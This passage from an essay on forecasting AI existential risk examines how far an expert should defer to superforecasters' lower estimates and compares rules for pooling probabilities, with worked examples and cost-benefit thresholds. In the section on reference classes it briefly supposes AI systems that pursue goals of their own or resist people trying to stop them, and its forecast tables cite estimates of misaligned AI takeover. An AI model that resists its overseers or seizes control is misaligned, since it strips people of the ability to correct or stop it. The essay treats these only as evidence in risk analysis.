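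The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% was about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Part of the difference may come from multiplying medians, since the product of medians can differ from the median of each person's product. People also make mistakes with long chains of premises that make the product too low. They may forget to assume that the earlier premises are true, or hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Good Judgment's survey asked the reviewers whether it had affected them.

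The number of steps also depends on how someone frames the problem. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith focuses on avoiding a catastrophe, when people should be thinking about how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state might also take several steps. If it takes four, each with an 80% chance of success, humanity has only a 41% chance of getting there. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly complained that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Carlsmith accepted that splitting an argument into premises can mislead, but added in the discussion of the draft that leaving it whole can hide how many things have to be true. He also included an appendix restating the argument with fewer premises.

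The chain argument is a reason for a discount only if the expert's estimate ignored the chain. Suppose an expert reaches 10% by intuition, then multiplies the probabilities of the steps and gets 4%. Both methods have known faults, so a fair compromise is the midpoint in log-odds, 6.4%, which is a discount of about 36%. Carlsmith had already multiplied the probabilities of his premises, so this argument gave him no further reason to lower his estimate.

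### How Carlsmith responded

Carlsmith moved somewhat towards the superforecasters, but not far. He had read their reviews, and the written arguments did not change his mind much. He was also unsure how far to trust their numbers without persuasive arguments, particularly on long-term questions. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

This last reason is a good one if the allowance was really in the number. When you expect a disagreement, learning of it should change your estimate less. Suppose our expert had thought there was an 80% chance that superforecasters would give a lower estimate, and would have gone up to 16% if they had not. To be consistent, the expert's present 10% must be the average of the two possible later estimates, so the lower forecast should take it to 8.5%:

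0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 8.5% = 10%.

The discount is only about 7%, but it can't be zero. As Carlsmith says, anyone who would have become more worried after a higher forecast must become at least slightly less worried after a lower one. He adds that the superforecasters' numbers, along with what markets and academic economists expect about growth, have made him more sceptical of his own view.

His response to the weak written arguments is less convincing, and he raises the objection himself. Successful forecasters may be better at judging how much weight to give each consideration, which is hard to explain in a review. If so, a panel's number could be more accurate than its members' arguments for it suggest.

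We also don't know which of Carlsmith's estimates to compare with the reviewers'. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, he raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% a year after writing the report, so the gap between him and the reviewers in 2023 was wider than the table suggests.

### Colleagues who learned from the same people

Experts often gain confidence from finding that their colleagues agree, but as with Cohen's Oxford philosophers, agreement is worth less when the views have a common source. A standard formula gives how much less. If n people's errors all have the same correlation r with one another, averaging their estimates is as informative as averaging those of

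n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent people. With 20 colleagues and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 1.9.

We don't know the correlation for AI experts. The meetup figures suggest many of the XPT's experts belonged to one community. The organisers also gave participants a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, most around 5%. One reader suggested that the experts had stayed close to those numbers while superforecasters felt freer to depart from them. The superforecasters' views were not independent either, since they saw the same list and worked in teams.

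Shared sources are no reason to think an argument is false, so they justify discounting only the part of an estimate that comes from other people's agreement. If our expert would have said 6% based on their own reasoning but went up to 10% because so many colleagues were worried, they should move most of the way back to 6%. Moving all the way back is a discount of 23%.

The discounts for selection, pessimism and shared sources overlap, so our expert should not add them together. A field that attracts pessimists will contain colleagues who agree with each other and give high estimates for volcanoes as well as AI. The agreement and the high estimates may both be signs of one bias, which needs to be corrected only once.

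### Four grounds for deferring

The AI researcher Thomas Larsen argued in 2026 that the views of superforecasters should hardly change anyone's estimate of AI risk. He gave four grounds for deferring to someone:

1. They have a visibly good record in exactly the subject at issue.
2. They belong to a group that strongly selects for true beliefs about it, as mathematics does.
3. They regularly make correct arguments about it that change your mind.
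4. They are much more intelligent than you and probably honest.

He denies that any of the four applies to superforecasters on AI.

Larsen's evidence about superforecasters' track record is that they have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. He anticipates the objection that benchmarks are a poor guide to AI's effects on the world. He doubts that superforecasters would have predicted those effects well either, but he knows of no systematic set of forecasts that would show this. In one small test of practical effects, the laboratory trial of AI assistance for novices, the superforecasters did better than the virologists.

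A reader who usually defers to superforecasters accepted that the benchmark results count against them, but wanted to see a calculation of how much. One way is to start from Clancy's odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters and multiply them by the strength of the evidence from the four AI results in the XPT. That evidence favours the experts by about 3 to 1 if we count the results as a single surprise, and by about 65 to 1 if we treat them as independent.

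| Evidence from the four AI results | Odds, panel to expert | Our expert's new estimate | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 3 to 1 | 3.25% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 for the experts | 1 to 1 | 5.5% | 27% |
| 65 to 1 for the experts | 1 to 22 | 9.6% | 2% |

The last row is close to Larsen's position. Our expert can reach it only by believing that the four results were independent and that skill at predicting test scores carries over completely to predicting extinction. Neither is plausible, because the four results are closely related and test scores are weak evidence about harm. The benchmark record is a good reason to cut a 50% discount to something like 30% or 40%, but not to refuse a discount entirely.

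On selection, Larsen points out that becoming a superforecaster is much less demanding than becoming a mathematician. Another forecaster guessed that perhaps 30–60% of full-time AI safety staff could qualify if they put in the time, since the main hurdle is making enough forecasts. This forecaster said superforecasters aren't the best at every question about the future, because chess players are better at forecasting which moves will be good, and grantmakers are probably better at predicting what a grant will achieve. The forecaster couldn't say whether long-term AI risk is more like chess or geopolitics.

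Weak selection is a problem for both sides, though. Nobody becomes an AI safety researcher by correctly predicting whether civilisations survive. The reader who asked for the mathematics noted that when a subject has no clear experts, people often conclude that their own view deserves more weight. It may deserve slightly more, but it hasn't been tested either.

Larsen compares deferring to superforecasters because of their intelligence to deferring to someone with a perfect score on an American college entrance exam. He is right that superforecasters aren't clever enough for others to simply believe them. But his list leaves out a common reason for trusting a panel, that combining many people's estimates cancels some of their errors. The median XPT forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, and this didn't require any participant to be especially wise. Combining estimates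 can't remove an error that everyone shares, though, such as dismissing recent AI progress as hype.

### The charge of circularity

In Larsen's experience, superforecasters are smart and reasonable but know little about AI, and they rely on considerations such as the low rate of extinction from past technologies. He thinks stronger arguments about AI itself defeat these. The most serious objection came from the reader, who replied that this was somewhat circular because Larsen was using his own views on how to reason about AI to dismiss people who disagreed with those views.

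Larsen admitted that he started from his own views but denied that this was circular. You have a reason to defer to people when they keep making arguments that you can see are correct. He thought superforecasters don't do this, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

This answer works, but it proves less than he needs. If the panel's arguments don't impress you, you lack one reason to trust the panel, but you still have the others and haven't gained a reason to distrust it. If you treated the bad arguments as evidence that the panel is unreliable, you would break the independence rule, as Alexander did.

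An expert can avoid circular reasoning by asking whether the forecasters know the main arguments. A former Metaculus employee who had often asked professional forecasters about AI risk found them barely aware of the arguments and uninterested in them. When somebody objected that the forecasters might just disagree, the former employee answered that people who disagree with an argument understand it and have a reply to it. This is only one person's recollection, but it is the kind of evidence an expert would need to justify a discount.

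### Inside the XPT

Peter McCluskey, whose account of the XPT is quoted at length by Astral Codex Ten, also questioned how well participants knew the subject. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, and believed the organisers had chosen them for having a respectable publication on one of the tournament's dangers. He expected experts chosen this way to beat random guessing, but perhaps not by much.

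McCluskey also thought the format left too little time for the important questions. There were 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to discuss a few cruxes, such as when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly AGI would go from human to superhuman ability.

McCluskey understood why someone who followed AI through the news would dismiss recent progress as hype, after 75 years of exaggerated claims. He believed the industry had switched to underselling its progress, but in 2022 he could not find evidence that would persuade the doubters. His main success was with the participant who was puzzled by causality. After McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causes, they thought the problem might be solvable.

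Another participant remembered a group in which only about a third of the members took part and one man said that extinction could happen only if God decided on it. This participant believed the organisers had mistakenly counted them as a superforecaster.

McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. The survey after the tournament roughly supports this. When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate moved 57% of the way, in log-odds, to the AI experts' 3%. The experts' figure would probably have risen too under the same assumption, so the true share may be smaller.

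The sceptical superforecasters in the 2023 collaboration learned the concerned group's arguments well enough to summarise them accurately, but their median forecast still ended at only 0.12%. If ignorance of the arguments explained the rest of the disagreement, they should have become much more worried. McCluskey's account may fairly describe many XPT participants, but knowing the arguments would not necessarily have changed their answers.

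The 2023 sceptics are an imperfect test because the organisers chose people whose estimates were already below 1%, so any superforecasters who found the arguments convincing when they first heard them would have been left out. Good Judgment's reviewers are a useful comparison because the company wanted reviews of Carlsmith's report, not a team of sceptics. They were all asked to assess a detailed case for concern, and they put the risk at 1% by 2070. They separately gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070.

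This suggests that an expert who considers the XPT panel uninformed should move towards a different number but keep the discount the same size. Moving halfway from our expert's 10% to the XPT's 0.38% gives 2.0%, while moving halfway to the reviewers' 1% gives 3.2%. The comparison is rough because the outcomes and deadlines differ, but moving towards an informed panel's estimate still lowers the expert's own considerably.

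### A new technology or a new species

Larsen thinks superforecasters use the wrong base rate, because superintelligent AI would be more like a new and more capable species than like earlier technologies. The sceptics McCluskey met used a different reference class, predictions about technology. They said that people who expect a new technology to have the largest effects are usually wrong, and that the internet did less for economic growth than enthusiasts had promised.

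The choice of class could account for the entire gap between the groups. Let w be the chance that the comparison with a new species is the right one, s the risk of extinction if it is, and t the risk if AI is more like an ordinary technology. Then

P(extinction) = w × s + (1 − w) × t.

If everyone agrees that s is 30% and t is close to zero, an AI expert who forecasts 3% must put w at 10%, and a superforecaster who forecasts 0.38% must put it at about 1.3%. The two could differ only on how likely AI is to be a more capable species, while agreeing on how dangerous such a species would be.

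Our expert, at 10%, would put w at 33%, and the panel, at 1%, would put it at 3.3%. To refuse a discount on this ground, the expert needs evidence about w that the panel has not considered. The comparison with other species is not enough by itself, because the concerned participants presented it to the sceptics in 2023 without persuading them, and one concerned participant became less worried after studying it.

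Evidence that AI systems pursue goals of their own, or resist people who try to stop them, would be directly relevant to w, because ordinary technologies do neither. If the expert has nothing that the panel lacks and gives both values of w equal weight, the average is 18% and the risk is 5.5%. This 27% discount amounts to partial deference.

### Which panel to answer to

The expert also has to decide whose forecasts count. Several groups of forecasters with good records have published estimates for AI, and their answers are far apart.

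| Forecasters | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Good Judgment's reviewers | May 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1% |
| Metaculus | Summer 2022 | Global catastrophe caused by AI | 6% |
| Metaculus | Summer 2023 | Global catastrophe caused by AI | 15% |
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first | 25% |

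Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with an excellent competitive record, and 13 of its members contributed to this estimate. The forecasts differ partly because they cover different outcomes. A misaligned AI could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, so a 25% chance of a takeover does not contradict a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe. But the definitions probably don't explain the whole spread. Metaculus and the XPT asked about similar events, and Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2022 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 30%, while the XPT's superforecasters put it at 9%.

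Even two groups of superforecasters can differ. Good Judgment's reviewers gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. The XPT's superforecasters gave 13% in the survey after the tournament, though they used a different definition of AGI.

People who prefer Samotsvety's estimate say that its members have better records than a typical superforecaster, especially on AI, and have probably thought about the subject for longer. Lifland, a member of the group, gave little weight to Metaculus, where anyone can take part and the incentives favor quick forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI there had done as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report. He also warned readers not to overestimate the precision of Samotsvety's numbers.

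The XPT had more superforecasters and paid them for predicting one another's forecasts, although the value of those payments is doubtful. Samotsvety may also suffer from the selection problem that affects AI experts, since people who spend a long time thinking about AI risk often feared it already. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment argues that even Metaculus's professional forecasters are not superforecasters, because superforecasting is a team process whose value comes from combining forecasts. The company sells that process, but the distinction is fair, since anyone who cites superforecasters' records should use forecasts made the same way.

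For our expert, the choice of panel matters more than the size of the discount. Moving halfway from 10% to 1% gives 3.2%, while moving halfway from 10% to Samotsvety's 25% gives 16%. An expert who looks at all the estimates first can always find a good panel whose estimate agrees with their own. It is fairer to write down what would make a panel trustworthy, such as its scored record on AI questions and how long its members studied the risk, before looking up its estimate. If several panels qualify, the expert should count all of them.

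### Stating two numbers

Most of these judgments are hard for others to check if the expert publishes only the result. It helps if the expert follows Gregory Lewis's advice to keep two estimates, one giving their own impression and an all-things-considered one that allows for other people's views, and publishes both.

Larsen thinks people should argue from their own impressions even if this makes their statements less accurate on average. He says that when everyone adjusts to everyone else, fewer new ideas appear and mistakes spread through the group. People also come to hold beliefs they can't explain as well as the person who first held them. The reader who defended superforecasters largely agreed, but wanted people to say whether an estimate was their own impression or adjusted for others' views, and to let outside opinion affect what they do. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers a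 similar compromise, acting on the outside view but keeping his own estimate intact so that others don't count the experts' opinion twice.

Suppose our expert moves halfway from 10% to the panel's 1% and publishes only the result, 3.2%. A second expert takes this as the specialists' view, moves halfway to the panel again and publishes 1.8%. A third does the same and publishes 1.3%. The specialists now seem to agree with the panel, although none of them has learned anything new about AI. If the first expert had also published the 10%, the others would have known that the 3.2% already included the discount.

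Carlsmith's response to the superforecasters has a milder version of this problem. He says he had already allowed for other people's lower estimates, but he doesn't say what his own estimate would have been otherwise. Readers therefore can't tell how much he has already discounted his 5%, or how much further he should discount it.

Keeping two numbers also makes it clear which to update when news arrives. A new argument or experiment should change the expert's own impression, and usually the all-things-considered estimate with it. If the panel changes its view without a new argument, only the all-things-considered estimate should change. If our expert's discount is 50% and the panel goes from 1% to 2%, that estimate rises from 3.2% to 4.5%, while the expert's own impression stays at 10%.

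## Combining the estimates and acting on them

An expert who publishes both an impression and an all-things-considered estimate needs a rule for getting from the first to the second. An official who has no view of their own and receives two estimates from two sets of advisers needs a rule for combining them. The discount is one such rule, and it fixes how far an estimate moves in log-odds. Other rules give very different answers when the estimates are as far apart as the 20% and 0.12% in the 2023 collaboration.

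### Two rules for the same pair

The simplest rule is to average the probabilities:

(20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2 ≈ 10%.

The main alternative averages the log-odds instead:

1. Convert each probability to odds. 20% becomes 0.25, and 0.12% becomes 0.0012014.
2. Multiply the odds and take the square root, which gives 0.01733. This is the geometric mean of the odds. Averaging the log-odds, −1.386 and −6.724, gives −4.055, which is the logarithm of the same number.
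3. Convert back to a probability: 0.01733 ÷ 1.01733 ≈ 1.7%.

Both rules also work with unequal weights. If the expert gets 10% of the weight, the average is

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% ≈ 2.1%,

and the log-odds pool is

0.1 × (−1.386) + 0.9 × (−6.724) = −6.190, or about 0.2%.

| Weight on the expert | Average of probabilities | Pool in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
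| 10% | 2.1% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0.32% | 0.13% |

With 10% of the weight on the expert, the average can't fall below 2%, however small the panel's estimate is. The log-odds pool has no such floor, and would have fallen to about 1 in 145 million if the panel had said 1 in a billion.

### If only one side has the right model

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average of probabilities. Suppose one of your advisers gives well-calibrated probabilities that use all the available information, the other adds nothing useful, and you can't tell which is which. Your own probability should be the average of theirs, weighted by the chance that each is the good adviser. This is the same calculation as for a safety argument that might be flawed.

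Averaging suits much of the dispute about AI, because the two groups in 2023 based their estimates on different models. But the weight on an expert's published estimate must be the chance that the estimate is the right credence, which may differ from the chance that the expert's model is right. Suppose the model implies a 40% risk, and the expert published 20% because the model might be wrong. If you give the model a 10% chance of being right, it should contribute 4 percentage points to your total. Applying that 10% weight to the published 20% would count the doubt about the model twice.

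Another objection in the post is that averaging log-odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%. A commenter proposed scaling the results up to 100%, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others. Forecasters who split AI catastrophe into accidents, misuse and deliberate takeover would run into this problem.

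Averages have their own weakness, as another commenter showed with a lottery. Suppose nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1%, which would make the ticket a very good bet, while the log-odds pool gives a much more sensible 1 in 20 million or so. Someone replied with a case in which the numbers could be the same but the outlier is right. Nine people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence, and they base their tiny estimates on the sequence's length. The tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19.

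### If everyone is reading the same evidence

Pooling in log-odds makes more sense if the forecasters share their evidence and differ because each misreads it a little. Suppose the evidence supports 1%, but one forecaster overstates the odds about fourfold and says 4%, while another understates them about fourfold and says 0.25%. The errors cancel in log-odds, and the pooled estimate is 1.0%. The average of the two probabilities is 2.1%, because the high estimate is 3 percentage points off and the low one only 0.75.

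A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who each check the same growing body of evidence at a random moment. Experts who look later know more, so their probabilities tend to be closer to 0 or 1. The log-odds pool gives extreme probabilities more influence, and it beat the average of the probabilities across a wide range of settings.

An extreme probability doesn't always reflect more evidence, though. In the post's example of 20 coin flips, someone who knows nothing about the coin will give any particular sequence about a one-in-a-million chance, while someone who gives one sequence a 10% chance is claiming to know something remarkable. Similarly, a forecaster could reach 0.12% just by noting that humanity has never gone extinct, but an expert at 20% must have either strong evidence or a serious bias.

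On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, the log-odds pool had a better Brier score than the average (0.116 versus 0.122, on a scale from 0 to 1). Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores more than the choice of rule did. The forecasts ranged from 1% to 99%, so the comparison is weak evidence about how to treat a probability as low as 0.12%.

The rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose researchers observe something ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Averaging the two sides' updated estimates, 71% and 1.2%, gives 36%, while updating the average of their original estimates gives 53%. The log-odds pool gives 15% in either order. Someone who averages can avoid the inconsistency by also updating the weights. The expert gave the catastrophe a higher probability and so was less surprised by the evidence, which should raise the expert's weight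 from 50% to 73%. With that weight, averaging the updated estimates also gives 53%.

Among forecasters who share a general outlook, much of the spread is probably noise, so a log-odds pool or a median is reasonable. Choosing between the two outlooks is more like choosing between models, which favours averaging the probabilities. For the 2023 groups, one could therefore average the medians of 20% and 0.12%, weighting each by the chance that its side is right. Equal weights move the 20% estimate only 15% of the way to 0.12% in log-odds. Even putting 90% of the weight on the lower estimate moves the higher one only 46% of the way.

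### Treating a credence as evidence

A third approach treats another person's credence as evidence, like the reading on an instrument. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) propose it in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, partly because the result of averaging depends on the order in which you meet people. If you are at 30% and average with someone at 50% and then with someone at 80%, you end at 60%, but in the opposite order you end at 52.5%.

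They assume that a reliable person is more likely to report a high credence in a claim when it is true. In the simplest version, the chance that she reports q is proportional to q if the claim is true and to 1 − q if it is false. A report of 80% is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so you multiply your odds by four. In general,

new odds = your odds × her odds.

Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race and each think there is an 80% chance that the same horse won. You each have odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying them gives new odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. No average could go above 80%. Easwaran and his co-authors call this increase synergy and consider it an advantage of their rule, because two people who noticed different things should be more confident together.

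Applied to 20% and 0.12%, the rule gives odds of 0.25 × 0.0012014, or a probability of 0.03%, which is a quarter of the sceptics' estimate. In this form of the rule, any credence below 50% counts as evidence against the claim. The rule also fails when two people each give a fair die a 1 in 6 chance of landing on six, because it lowers the chance to 1 in 26.

We can correct this by measuring each person's evidence from where they started. If both started with odds of s, then

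new odds = expert's odds × panel's odds ÷ s.

| Shared starting probability | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.12% | 20% |

In the last row, the sceptics' estimate did not change, so they found no evidence either way, and only the expert's evidence shifts the combined estimate from its starting point. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting estimate, which the two groups disagreed about.

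The simple rule also requires people to be equally reliable and have completely independent evidence, although Easwaran and colleagues offer modified versions for other cases. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) defends the rule for opinions about objective chances, where using it amounts to adding the other person's evidence to your own. The paper also shows that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts. The rule fits the 2023 groups poorly because they spent eight weeks sharing their evidence.

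### Extremizing and shared evidence

Some forecasters "extremize" the pooled estimate by raising its odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. They reason that each person knows only part of the evidence and is therefore more cautious than someone who knew all of it would be.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* has an example where squaring the pooled odds gives the right answer. Two experts start at 50%, each finds separate evidence that favours "no" by 3 to 1, and each ends at 25%. Their combined evidence favours "no" by 9 to 1, so the right answer is 10%. Their pooled odds are 1/3, and squaring them gives 1/9, a probability of 10%. But if the two experts had read the same report, the right answer would be 25%, and squaring the odds would count the report twice.

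In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested extremizing on forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. It improved accuracy, and the best power was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. The pool of 20% and 0.12% would become 0.9% at the lower power and about 1 in 8 million at the higher one, so the choice of power would affect the result more than either side's beliefs about AI. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score and made the logarithmic score worse.

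Shared evidence makes extremizing especially dangerous in a large group. If all 11 sceptics had said 0.12% and we treated their evidence as independent, multiplying their odds would give a probability of about 1 in 10³². They had mostly read the same essays and considered the same history, so their agreement can't justify a probability anywhere near that low.

Extremizing can also move an estimate in the wrong direction when an event starts out unlikely. Suppose two experts start at 10%, and separate discoveries raise each of them to 25%. Combining their evidence should raise them both to 50%, but squaring their pooled odds would lower them to 10%. An estimate of extinction risk well below 50% may also have risen from something much lower, so an expert has no good reason to extremize it.

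### Cooke's classical model

All these rules leave open how much weight each person deserves. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, sets the weights by testing people. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method of this kind and "fairly demanding". The organisers ask calibration questions from the same field as the questions they care about. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the organisers will learn them. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a middle value and a range with a 90% chance of containing the truth.

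The model gives each expert two scores:

- The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's results would be if their stated probabilities were accurate. If seven or more of ten true values fall outside the 90% ranges, the score is tiny, because an accurate expert would do that badly only about once in 110,000 tests.
- The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges so wide that they were useless.

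An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight. The organisers choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions.

Suppose Ada scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information, Bo scores 0.05 and 2, and Cy scores 0.001 and 3. Cy's ranges are the narrowest, but they usually miss the truth, and a calibration cutoff of 0.01 excludes him. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.5 for Ada and 0.1 for Bo, so Ada gets 83% of the weight and Bo gets 17%. The model then uses these weights to average their probabilities.

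Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects such as ice sheets and invasive fish. The best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst's. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but the researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, performance weights did better in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that favorable to performance weights would be about 0.1%.

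The improvement came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones, but somewhat less well calibrated. Earlier tests by other researchers had given conflicting results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and a later test of 40 studies found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that those tests removed one question at a time, which raises the weight of experts who did badly on it. The criticism is fair, though Cooke was defending his own method. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 studies in the later evidence base, with 516 experts and 6,508 answers to calibration questions.

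The classical model depends on calibration questions that test the skill you care about. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, acknowledge that judgments are hard to validate because people ask experts when other data are missing. Someone studying ice sheets can ask about measurements that scientists will soon make. For extinction, the closest available questions are about AI benchmarks, energy prices or laboratory work. Scoring forecasters on the XPT's AI questions would give experts more weight, while scoring them on the green hydrogen question would give superforecasters more. Neither would clearly show who is better at predicting extinction, since accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-run risk.

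The cutoff can also leave very few experts. In 12 of the 33 studies, the best version of the performance-weighted forecast was identical to a single expert's. That may do little harm when the experts roughly agree, but in a panel drawn from both sides of the AI dispute, answers to a few test questions could move the combined estimate from about 0.12% to about 20%. The model would be more useful for parts of the problem that events will settle, such as how soon AI can do particular jobs.

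### What Clancy's study recommends under each forecast

Clancy's study of faster science shows how much a decision can depend on whose forecasts someone uses. His model compares the present pace of science with a one-year pause. An extra year of science makes later generations slightly richer and healthier but also brings forward a period in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses. He had to make many assumptions to derive the yearly risks in that period from XPT forecasts, and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity.

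| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death from an engineered pandemic | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Benefit of $1 spent on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Yearly risk of extinction in the dangerous period | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Future value above which a pause is better | 19,000–91,000 years | 95–472 years |

The second row compares the benefit with that of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It uses his more realistic model of health, in which the benefit would be 69 without any added danger. If we leave out extinction, the two groups' forecasts lead to the same decision. The added risk of death would have to reach about 0.13% a year, more than three times the experts' figure, before a pause was better.

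Extinction changes the result because it would also destroy the value of the long-term future. The last row measures that value in years of the whole world's present wellbeing. Someone who thinks the future is worth 1,000 such years should prefer the pause if they use the experts' forecasts, but faster science if they use the superforecasters'. Clancy also expresses the difference through discount rates, which reduce the value of wellbeing for each year it lies in the future. In his more realistic model, the experts' forecasts favour a pause if the discount rate is below about 1.4% a year, while the superforecasters' favour one only if it is below about 0.05%.

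He gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. If the experts are right, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so slowing science wouldn't help. He also sees an even chance that faster science would lower the risk by producing defences sooner. That leaves

25% × 50% × 50% ≈ 6%

as the chance that faster science is not worth the danger. He concludes that governments and funders should speed up science and separately pay for measures that reduce the risk.

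But he acknowledges that a 6% chance of being wrong could still change the decision if the loss were large enough. If we leave out his two even chances and pool the yearly extinction risks with three quarters of the weight on the superforecasters, the average is about 1 in 17,000. A pause would then be better if the future were worth more than about 500 years. The log-odds pool is about 1 in 180,000, which puts the threshold at more than 5,000 years. Even someone who mostly trusts the superforecasters could therefore reach either decision, depending on the pooling rule.

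### When the same precaution makes sense at 0.1% and 20%

Several sceptics in the 2023 collaboration thought the disagreement mattered less for policy than you would expect from the numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes one who called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance, because both are too high. But this argument was about a 1% risk, and the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe was only 0.12%. Whether it still holds at 0.12% depends on which precaution governments are considering.

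Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that a precaution removes, and C the precaution's cost. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the precaution is worth buying if

p × r × L > C, or p > C ÷ (r × L).

Suppose the loss is $1,000 trillion, about $125,000 for each person now alive. A testing programme would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. Its threshold is

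$10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $1,000 trillion) = 0.01%.

Someone at 0.1% and someone at 20% should both support it. Now suppose a long pause in AI development would cost $5 trillion and remove half the risk. Its threshold is

$5 trillion ÷ (0.5 × $1,000 trillion) = 1%.

The person at 20% should support the pause and the person at 0.1% should oppose it.

| Estimate | Expected saving from testing (cost $10 billion) | Expected saving from a pause (cost $5 trillion) |
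|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $0.5 trillion |
| 0.2% (log-odds pool, 10% weight on the expert) | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| 2.1% (average, 10% weight on the expert) | $2.1 trillion | $10.5 trillion |
| 20% | $20 trillion | $100 trillion |

An official can therefore approve the tests without deciding who is right about AI. The decision on the pause depends heavily on the pooling rule. If the official takes a weighted average of 20% and 0.12%, the result is above 1% if the expert gets more than 4.4% of the weight. In a log-odds pool, the expert needs about 40% of the weight.

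People may also disagree about how well a precaution works. A sceptic might think companies would fix dangerous systems anyway, so the tests would remove only a hundredth of the risk. The threshold would then rise to 0.1%, and the sceptic would have little reason to support the programme. Even if a measure passes the threshold, funders must weigh it against others, such as defences against pandemics. In the XPT, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, so they could agree on a priority despite their different estimates.

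### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Critics of this kind of calculation object that a large enough loss can justify almost anything. Clancy illustrates the problem with a one-in-a-trillion chance that humans will colonise the galaxy, increase their numbers a billionfold and survive for billions of years. Multiplying the three numbers gives

10⁻¹² × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10⁶,

so this remote possibility is worth at least a million years of the world's present wellbeing. That is well above even the superforecasters' thresholds, and it would make slowing science the better choice whichever group is right. A guess that nobody can check would have decided the policy. Someone else could reverse the decision by guessing that faster science makes colonisation slightly more likely. Clancy is reluctant to extend his model that far beyond historical experience, and treats such calculations more as thought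 experiments.

The objection is a good reason not to let a guess about the distant future settle a policy, but it does not apply to the testing programme. At a probability of 0.12%, the programme's expected benefits far exceeded its cost without counting future generations. With the loss limited to $1,000 trillion, very small probabilities stop mattering. At one in a million, the programme would save an expected $100 million and cost $10 billion, so the official should reject it. But 0.12% is not that small. A reactor with a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a core melt has about a 0.2% chance over 40 years, and few people would say its emergency cooling system guards against a negligible risk.

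A similar problem can arise when the loss is limited but someone claims a very high probability. If you average, giving 0.1% of the weight to a stranger who is certain of doom adds about 0.1 percentage points to your estimate, ten times the threshold for the testing programme. But another stranger might be just as certain that the tests themselves would cause the catastrophe, and if you gave both the same weight, their claims would cancel out. A claim therefore needs some support, such as relevant knowledge, a good record or an argument that others can examine, before it gets any weight. AI experts have at least relevant knowledge and arguments that others can examine, so their estimates deserve more weight than a stranger's.
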